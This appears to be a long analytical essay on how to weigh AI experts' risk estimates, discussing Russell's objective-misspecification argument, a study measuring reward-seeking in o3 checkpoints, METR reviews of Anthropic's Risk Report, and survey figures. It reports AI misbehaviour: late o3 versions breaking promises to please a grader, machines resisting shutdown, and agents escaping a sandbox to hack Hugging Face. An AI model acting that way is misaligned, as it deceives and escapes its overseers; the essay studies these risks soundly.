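Russell's own warning should also be checked for reliance on the lost paradigm, especially as deep learning researchers had dismissed him as "GOFAI". He argues that AI has a "standard model", in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. People can't specify everything they care about, he says, so a very capable machine will harm whatever they left out. It will also resist being switched off, for the same reason Bengio gives.

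Russell's argument doesn't require symbolic AI. His example of present harm is social media algorithms, which are trained systems that learn to get more clicks by changing what users want. His colleagues' label was therefore a poor basis for judging his argument.

The argument does assume that a machine pursues the objective its makers gave it, and language models fit this assumption badly. Their objective in the first stage of training is to predict the next word. A model that wanted to predict words well might try to make people write more predictable sentences, but models don't do this. Pope compares them to water, which settles at the lowest point it can reach but never digs a deeper hole. He thinks training for an objective hardly ever produces a machine that wants to maximise it.

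Russell's premise therefore needs rewording. A trained network pursues whatever training happened to instil, if it pursues anything consistently. Developers then have two problems where Russell described one. They have to choose the right thing to reward, and they have to find out whether the model learned to pursue that or something that usually accompanied it. Even a perfect objective would solve only the first problem. Russell's preferred remedy, designing machines to be unsure of what people want, is also harder to apply when nobody writes the machine's goals.

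Language models help to answer an objection from the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks, who thought that a program couldn't be clever enough to subvert human society for the sake of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell agreed that it might understand them perfectly well, but said that they still would not count as problems for the machine. An older worry, that an AI would take an instruction too literally, has become less plausible because current models are good at working out what people mean, though that doesn't guarantee they will act on it.

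### A test of what models learn to want

The premises about goals make sense for a trained network, but only experiments can show how far they are true of one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on OpenAI's model o3, using versions saved at different points in a long reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

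In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores each of the model's attempts. The model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues call the second reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

To separate them, the researchers changed what the model believed. They took two copies of the same saved version and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as training manuals and transcripts of company meetings. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used training because a capable model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt or suspect a test. They always gave the grader and another party opposing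 preferences because, in early trials, a model that learned what one party wanted tended to assume that the others wanted it too.

Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
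| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubles the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplies them by about 68 in the late version. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while how they resolved conflicts between other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, changed much less. The researchers had also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party.

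These results support the premise that capability doesn't bring good goals, since more capability training made the model more inclined to side with the grader against its developers. Nobody at OpenAI set out to build in that inclination, which counts against LeCun's reassurance. Brooks's objection is also weaker, because the late version broke promises even when it acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning.

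Part of Pope's case has also weakened. In 2023 he was describing models that learned mostly by predicting text, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning at the end. Developers have since used far more of it, so the substitution test should be applied to his reassurance too, replacing the model he had in mind with a heavily reinforced one. His claim that training hardly ever makes a model aim at its training objective may still hold for prediction, but it seems less likely to hold for reinforcement learning.

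But pleasing a grader on coding tasks is very different from wanting to take over the world. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and a finished product goes through safety training that these versions lacked. Pope could also point to the 9%. When the late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it was nearly always honest, so good grading does produce good behaviour. However, this works only while the model thinks a grader is present and knows what that grader rewards. A reward-seeking model that believes nobody is scoring it has no particular reason to do what its developers want.

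### Why the risk is low at present

A machine with bad goals is dangerous only if it can do serious damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. The argument begins with the claim that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would struggle to do much harm without being noticed. Later steps concern the models' goals and the company's monitoring.

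Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, rather than safeguards or training that had given the models good goals. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was a careful but fairly brief outside reading of the evidence Anthropic had written up, and they did not test the models independently.

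So one of the best-informed reassurances available in 2026 depends heavily on a claim about capability, as Ng's did. The claim is much better than his because it concerns particular models at a particular date, and nobody is suggesting that it will stay true. But a listener who repeats it in 2028 without checking will make much the same mistake as someone who still relies on the Mars comparison.

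There are already signs that this reassurance won't last long. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant abilities are improving and getting harder to measure. The difficulty of measuring them weakens the reassurance even while the models are still limited, because a listener can rely on a limit only if somebody can tell where it is.

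### Revising the claim or discounting the person

If a claim about risk depends heavily on an approach to AI that lost, a listener should revise the claim, which is different from trusting the expert less. In the example of the two experts from 1995, she can lower the first expert's reassurance from 95% to 60% and still think as highly of the expert as before. If she only trusted the experts less, she would discount both claims by the same amount, which is too little for the first and too much for the second.

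The listener also has to check whether the expert has already revised the estimate. If the first expert now says 60%, lowering that figure further for the same lost premise would count one mistake twice. If the expert still says 95% and gives no new reason, the listener should lower the figure herself. The failure to revise is also new evidence of poor judgment, and probably better evidence than the original bet, which many sensible people would have made in 1995. If the expert keeps the old figure but offers a new reason, such as a plan for supervising capable machines, the listener should check that argument as she would check anyone's, and be a little suspicious that it supports exactly the old figure.

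Listeners should revise their confidence in Yudkowsky's warning in this way. Someone who found it convincing in 2008 should now be less confident that machines will overtake people within hours, and less confident of catastrophe to the extent that she expected it because of that speed. The premises about goals never depended on the small team or the self-rewriting program, so neither gives her a reason to lower her confidence in them.

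## Named experts and the balance of opinion

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun backed neural networks when few others did, and their approach won. Weighting experts by the approach they backed therefore gives all three the same weight on AI risk, but LeCun disagrees sharply with the other two. In October 2026 Hinton put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next few decades at 10% to 20%, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC in 2023 that he put the probability of a catastrophe at around 20%. LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he isn't worried "at all", in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

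Hinton, Bengio and LeCun offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison on this subject. They made the same bet and got the same result, so the bet can't explain why they disagree about risk. Three people are too few to show what does, especially as they differ in other ways. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the danger, Bengio founded a non-profit safety laboratory, and LeCun spent twelve years at Meta and now has his own company.

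Their dispute is mostly about goals and control. Hinton argues that an AI with a harmless goal may work out subgoals that give it a reason to get rid of people, as Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He and LeCun also draw opposite lessons from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI got out of their test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Hinton says that a few years ago people would have called this pure fantasy. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the real fault was a leaky, badly designed sandbox.

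LeCun is probably right that a better sandbox would have stopped the agents. But nobody asked them to break into another company. If they did so to finish their task, his description supports Hinton's point about subgoals.

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. They take such deep disagreement among AI's leading scientists as a sign of an immature field. AI companies can train powerful systems without understanding them, whereas physicists who don't understand a bomb can't build one, so the field's immaturity is not reassuring in the way it usually would be. That is a good reason not to take comfort from LeCun's dissent, but it doesn't justify treating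 the three laureates' views as a two-to-one vote, since they have been reading and arguing with each other for decades.

Hinton's track record has also been used to discount his views on AI risk, even though he backed the approach that won. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's predictions had all been wrong and that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist says it. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, and "all" is unfair to someone who was right about neural networks. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything, only conveying that something very serious might happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. This only partly answers Huang. Unlike Hinton's forecast about radiologists, his estimate of a 10% to 20% risk wouldn't be proved wrong if humanity survived, but for the same reason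 he has no record of getting such estimates right.

### LeCun's second bet

LeCun has since made another bet, this time against large language models, the method that most of the industry uses. He thinks they are a dead end on the way to human-level AI, and left Meta to build "world models", as Dina (2026) describes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. A world model learns to predict what will happen in its surroundings if it takes a particular action. By June he was raising a billion dollars for the project, according to Constantin (2026) in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*.

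Some of his claims have already proved wrong. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that an object on a table obviously moves when you push the table, but that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly.

In 2023 he offered a mathematical argument. Suppose that each word a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from. The probability that an answer of n words is still correct is then

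P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets one word in a thousand wrong, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-word answer about 1 in 22,000. Yet models now write chains of reasoning at least that long and finish with a correct proof. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, and a model that notices a false step can go back and try something else. LeCun did say the problem could be fixed with a major redesign, and he could argue that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems was one, much as Marcus counts today's systems as hybrids.

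LeCun's main claim is still unresolved. In Seoul in October 2026 he granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which he said involve predictable sequences, but he expected the next breakthrough to come from elsewhere. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026) reports his favourite comparison, that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours but no company has yet built a fully self-driving car. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026) reports that later that month he and Randall Balestriero published a study in which a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. This is evidence that increasing a model's size is an inefficient way to give it an understanding of the physical world, but it doesn't show that systems built around language models can't reach that understanding.

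His remarks about sandboxes hardly depend on this second bet. But in May 2024 he also wrote that before anyone worries urgently about controlling machines much smarter than people, somebody needs the beginnings of a design for one smarter than a house cat. That reassurance depends almost entirely on the bet. It is also hard to maintain about systems that prove open conjectures in mathematics, even if cats are still better at physical tasks such as jumping onto a counter.

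### Ten experts and their bets

The table lists what ten prominent people bet on, what happened, and what they now think about AI risk. It relies on their own statements, except for the description of Pearl as worried, which is based on the LessWrong footnote.

| Expert | Bet | Kind of bet | Standing in late 2026 | Reaction to losing | View of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Neural networks | Career | Won | | Worried |
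| | Deep learning will beat radiologists by 2021 | Dated forecast | Lost | Says the timing was wrong | |
| Bengio | Neural networks | Career | Won | | Worried |
| LeCun | Neural networks | Career | Won | | Unworried |
| | Language models are a dead end | Career and forecast | Open, with some supporting claims refuted | Grants their success at mathematics and code, keeps the bet | |
| Hofstadter | One-way networks can't think deeply | Impossibility | Looks lost | Revised his view | Worried |
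| Marcus | Deep learning is nearing a limit | Forecast | Lost | Says that today's systems are hybrids | Worried about misuse more than extinction |
| Pearl | Machines need explicit models of cause | Career and impossibility | Behind | Partly revised his view | Worried |
| Mitchell | Genetic algorithms and analogy | Choice of topic | No clear loss | | Doubts the existential threat |
| Brooks | Simple robots that react to the world without a central model of it | Career | Mixed | Scores his own forecasts every year | Unworried |
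| Sutton | General methods plus computing power | Career and forecast | Largely won | | Expects AI to succeed humanity, and doesn't mind |
| Russell | Doubts language models are the route to real intelligence | Mild doubt | Open | | Worried |

Experts who have had a claim about AI refuted disagree about its risks. Among them, Hinton and Hofstadter are worried, LeCun isn't, and Marcus is somewhere in between. Marcus signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but he has stressed that mediocre AI in wide use can do great harm without being close to superintelligent.

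Rodney Brooks has the best claim to a proper track record. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and he has reviewed it every New Year since. He marks his own work, which is a weakness, but hardly anyone else in the table has fixed the questions in advance. His reassurance about AI risk predates the list. In a later survey of risk scepticism, Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean quote him as blaming the worry on a "fundamental error", mistaking real advances in one aspect of AI for progress towards "sentient volitional intelligence". His argument is partly a claim about capability, which is now dated, and partly an assumption that only a sentient machine could be dangerous, which Russell rejects.

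Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is hard to classify for a different reason. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) he argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power always end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. Language models seem to support that view, but in 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he thought they were the wrong approach, because they imitate people instead of learning from experience. On risk, he expects AI to take over from humanity eventually and thinks people should prepare for this rather than resist it. Listeners can't correct for that attitude by changing how much they trust his forecasts, because he might agree with Hinton about what will happen and disagree on the moral question of whether it would be bad.

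Russell fits least well of all, and people have misclassified him at least twice. Deep learning researchers took him for a supporter of symbolic AI. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of an AI institute in Seattle, counted him as unworried. Etzioni had asked leading AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. About two thirds said in more than 25 years, and a quarter said never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They said that Etzioni had never asked anyone about a threat, and that by his logic people should also ignore climate change. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear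 physicist alive, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

Russell is neither a winner nor a loser so far. He never backed neural networks, and his answer to Etzioni will prove wrong if superintelligence arrives before 2041. In 2023 he told CNN that he had been "mostly skeptical" of large language models as a route to real intelligence. He also called them one piece of a jigsaw puzzle whose shape nobody yet knows, and he took the view of Microsoft researchers that GPT-4 showed sparks of general intelligence as a serious reason to think again. If language models turn out to need no further pieces, he will have been wrong, though he hedged heavily. That wouldn't weaken his warning, since he told CNN that because nobody understands how these models work, nobody can show that they are safe.

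### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter is the clearest case of an expert who backed the wrong approach to AI and admitted it. A cognitive scientist at Indiana University, he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, mathematics and self-reference that drew many young people into AI. He thought that intelligence depends on flexible analogies and on a system's ability to represent itself, and he thought little of brute computation. In the book he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and so might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. In 1997 the world champion lost to IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

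He was still dismissive in June 2022. In an article for The Economist, he described asking GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time. It answered October 2016, and he concluded that the model had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about.

A year later he told the podcast Game Thinking that his core beliefs were collapsing, which he found traumatic and thought about almost every day. He listed the things he had not expected machines to do, from chess and Go to translation and answering hard questions in ordinary language, and said human beings are "soon going to be eclipsed". The networks inside these systems pass signals in only one direction, and he said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of that. He could have defended his earlier view by pointing out that a language model takes its own output as input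 before it produces the next word, which is a kind of loop, but he said instead that he had been naive.

Hofstadter's change of mind should move a listener a good deal on AI's capability. He had spent more than forty years on the opposite view, had no product to sell, and plainly hated the conclusion, so any bias he had was against it.

It should change her views on goals and control much less. He said it was conceivable but unclear that AI would destroy humanity, and he offered no new argument about what goals machines will have or whether people can restrain them. The worry wasn't new to him, since in 2000 he had organised a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. He seems to have thought all along that such machines would be a calamity for human beings, and in 2023 he changed his mind about how soon they would arrive. He hadn't become an admirer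 of AI either. The month after the interview came out, he complained in The Atlantic that an essay GPT-4 had produced in his name, on why he wrote his famous book, sounded nothing like him and got the story wrong.

Melanie Mitchell was Hofstadter's doctoral student, and together they built Copycat, a program that solved analogy puzzles with strings of letters. She knows his ideas as well as anyone and has seen the same AI systems, but she hasn't adopted his view of the risk. They are a second example, this time from an approach that didn't win, of people with the same intellectual background disagreeing about risk.

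### How experts explain a failed forecast

Most people who lose a bet don't react as Hofstadter did. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which reported his two decades of forecasts by political commentators, also describes what the commentators told him when events went against them. He sorted their explanations into seven kinds:

- The conditions for the forecast never came about.
- An outside shock interfered.
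- It nearly happened.
- It will still happen, just later.
- Politics is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite error would have been worse.
- Unlikely things sometimes happen.

He could check whether the excuses were hiding a failure to update. Before the event, he asked experts how likely each outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. Their answers, combined with their confidence in their own view, determined how much they should change their minds. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her own view, and says that a certain outcome has a 20% chance if she is right and an 80% chance if her rival is. If that outcome occurs, she should multiply her odds of 4 to 1 by 0.2/0.8, which gives odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. If she says she is still 75% sure, she has moved only 5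 of the 30 percentage points that her earlier answers implied.

Tetlock found that experts whose predictions had been right changed their beliefs about as much as they should, while those who had been wrong changed theirs much too little. Experts with one big idea were the worst at this, and they also made the most excuses for their wrong predictions. The more an expert relied on excuses, the less she changed her mind. But Tetlock didn't think the excuses were always bad, because sometimes an outside shock really had upset the prediction.

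All this is easy to recognise in AI, including among people who backed the approach that won. When the New York Times asked Hinton in 2025 about his prediction on radiologists, he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. This narrows the claim and puts off the date. Both changes may be fair, but someone who was simply wrong would also make them. A defender of Cyc who says it needs more rules is claiming that the conditions for its success were never met.

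Experts whose forecasts about AI failed have reacted in several ways. Hofstadter revised his whole view of what produces thought. Pearl conceded that text may contain causal information but kept the rest of his view. Yudkowsky has admitted that he misjudged neural networks but kept his conclusion about the danger. Marcus says that the systems that beat his forecast contain the symbols he asked for. Minsky and Papert reacted worst, since in 1988 they repeated their 1969 claim about many-layered networks more firmly.

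An expert who admits an error is right to keep a conclusion that never depended on it, even if doing so looks evasive. Yudkowsky's conclusion, for example, rests on premises about goals, which don't depend on his error. Marcus's defence is harder to assess, though he didn't invent the category of hybrids to save his forecast.

### Is the reaction better evidence than the loss?

There is a good case that an expert's reaction to losing a bet on an approach to AI is better evidence of judgment than the loss itself. The bet is a single observation from decades ago, and so many people lost that losing shows little. Their reactions are more recent and vary more. Invented figures from the earlier worked example illustrate the size of the effect. There, an expert who lost had a 43% chance of being a good judge, compared with 50% for an expert whose bets are unknown. Suppose that after losing, 60%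 of good judges revise their views properly and 30% of ordinary ones do. An expert who lost then has a 60% chance of being a good judge if they revised properly and a 30% chance if they didn't. On these figures, an expert who lost and revised properly deserves slightly more trust than one whose record is unknown.

The forecasting tournaments support this too. Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that people's commitment to revising their beliefs and improving themselves was the strongest predictor of becoming a superforecaster, roughly three times as strong as intelligence.

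But the details of that research don't flatter dramatic converts. When Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) looked at how forecasters in the tournament changed their estimates, the accurate ones made frequent, small revisions. Those who changed rarely and by a lot did worse. There is a mathematical reason to be suspicious of big swings. A well-calibrated person's probability today should equal the average of what she expects it to be later, because if she expected to be more worried next year she should be more worried already. So if she gives something a 1% chance now, the chance x that her estimate will be at 50% or more next year has to satisfy

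0.5 × x ≤ 0.01

which means that x is at most 2%. It can happen to a good judge, if something very surprising turns up. Usually, though, someone who goes from 1% to 50% was too sure of himself at 1%. Hofstadter's reversal is therefore evidence of honesty now and of overconfidence before, and a listener should count both.

Rewarding people who change their minds could also introduce a bias. Since 2022 the surprises in AI have mostly been about how fast it is improving, so most of the famous conversions have been towards worry, as with Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter. A listener who gives extra weight to anyone who has become more worried is judging experts by their answer to the question in dispute. She can avoid this by looking only at how they responded to evidence about what AI can do, since everyone can see those results. LeCun then gets some credit for granting that language models are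 good at mathematics, as does someone who expected a machine to far surpass humanity within hours and has dropped that view.

An expert who hasn't been proved wrong has nothing to revise. If LeCun gave up world models in 2026 because other people were impressed by language models, he would look open-minded but might be making a mistake. On balance, an expert's reaction does seem to be the better evidence once a claim has clearly failed, as with the table and the pushed object, but while a bet is still open, it mostly shows how agreeable the expert is.

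### What a discount would do to the estimates

The check below tests how much the overall picture would change if a listener applied the discount to everyone. Most of the ten people in the table have never published a probability, so the check adds five others who have. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists figures for Yudkowsky, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives figures for Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

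| Expert | Published estimate | Figure used |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Not worried "at all" | 0% |
| Hubinger | Over 10%, within a decade | 10% |
| Hinton | 10–20%, in the coming decades | 15% |
| Amodei | 10–25% | 17.5% |
| Bengio | Around 20% (2023) | 20% |
| Irving | About 50%, no time span | 50% |
| Hendrycks | Over 80% | 80% |
| Yudkowsky | Over 95% | 95% |

A critic could say that two of the eight made losing bets. Yudkowsky expected some other method to reach advanced AI before neural networks did, and LeCun bet against language models. LeCun's main claim is still open, so the results below also cover the case where only one of the two bets counts as lost. Each cell gives the mean, then the median.

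| Who counts as having lost | Full weight | Half weight | No weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 35.9%, 18.8% | 34.3%, 18.8% | 32.1%, 18.8% |
| Only Yudkowsky | 35.9%, 18.8% | 32.0%, 17.5% | 27.5%, 17.5% |
| Only LeCun | 35.9%, 18.8% | 38.3%, 20.0% | 41.1%, 20.0% |

Discounting both men's estimates makes little difference. Leaving both out lowers the mean by less than four points and doesn't change the median, because one estimate is at the top of the range and the other at the bottom. Discounting only one moves the mean by up to eight points, down if it is the high estimate and up if it is the low one. The result depends more on which man is judged to have backed the wrong approach than on how large the discount is.

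Other choices matter more than either. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives Hinton's independent assessment as more than 50%, and his 10% to 20% appears to be that figure adjusted for the opinions of people he respects. Using 50% for him instead of 15% raises the median from 18.8% to 35%, far more than any discount in the table does. Adding the sceptics Marcus, Mitchell and Brooks at 1% each, which is a guess at their views, would lower the mean at full weight from 35.9% to 26.4%.

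The sample is hand-picked and leans towards people who are famous for being worried. The figures also measure different things. Some are for extinction, while Bengio's is for catastrophe, which could cover much more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a disaster catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of humanity and people can recover from it, and existential only if they never can. A permanent loss of control over the future would therefore be existential even if nobody died. The time spans run from a decade to no limit. Another estimate, 70% by Marcus Williams of OpenAI, is for the next three years and assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so averaging it with the others would make even less sense.

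Shendruk thinks the numbers are worthless. Nobody has measured anything, so each is "a hunch with a percent sign" backed by the speaker's reputation. If she is right, the figures are pure testimony, and a speaker's poor judgment ought to count against them. Hinton partly agrees. He told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% seemed reasonable but that nobody knows how to work it out, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He also said that it would be silly to put it at only 1%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside the laboratories, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. On that reading, the numbers are still informative, because they show that the speaker can't rule the danger out, but it makes little sense to calculate their mean to a decimal place.

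### The rest of the field

A large survey avoids the problem of picking famous people. The biggest one with published figures on risk is still the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. Both are far below the 18.8% and 35.9% of the eight famous experts. Among people who chose to attend a Harvard event on AI risk, the mean was 50.5%. The choice of whom to ask affects the result far more than any reasonable discount for having backed the wrong approach.

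The wording of the question also affects the answers. The 2023 survey asked a different group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. This can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, yet the median answer was higher, at 10%. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) argues that asking people to put a probability on a ready-made disaster steers them towards extremes, and prefers a University College London survey that used open-ended questions. The objection has some merit, but open-ended questions have the opposite fault. People mention whatever is on their minds, so a researcher who would put extinction at 5% if asked may well write about job losses and fake videos.

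Opinion has probably shifted since 2023. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Their view on policy doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might easily want to slow down because she considers even that chance too high.

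Many of the recent warnings come from people whose approach is winning. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. They warned of "a real risk" that AI improves faster than people can understand or control it. Jared Kaplan, whose scaling formula helped start the AI race, was among them. Resentment at having backed the wrong method can't explain their warning, and most of them own shares in these companies, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. But the request is fairly mild, and people who joined AI companies because they expected AI to be enormously powerful were always likely to find its power alarming.

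Researchers who use the same methods still disagree. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than company staff that it would lead to explosive growth. Nearly everyone in the field now works on neural networks, so judging experts by whether they backed neural networks can't help a listener decide between the two groups.

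Applying the discount to the whole field would require data on how risk estimates differ between people who backed the right approach and people who backed the wrong one, and nobody has collected it. A rough calculation suggests that the discount wouldn't change the average estimate much. Suppose the 76% of researchers who doubted in 2025 that scaling would be enough all count as wrong, and that they put the risk at 14% on average, while the other 24% put it at 23%. The overall average is then about 16.2%, as in the 2023 survey. Halving the weight of every doubter raises it to 17.5%.
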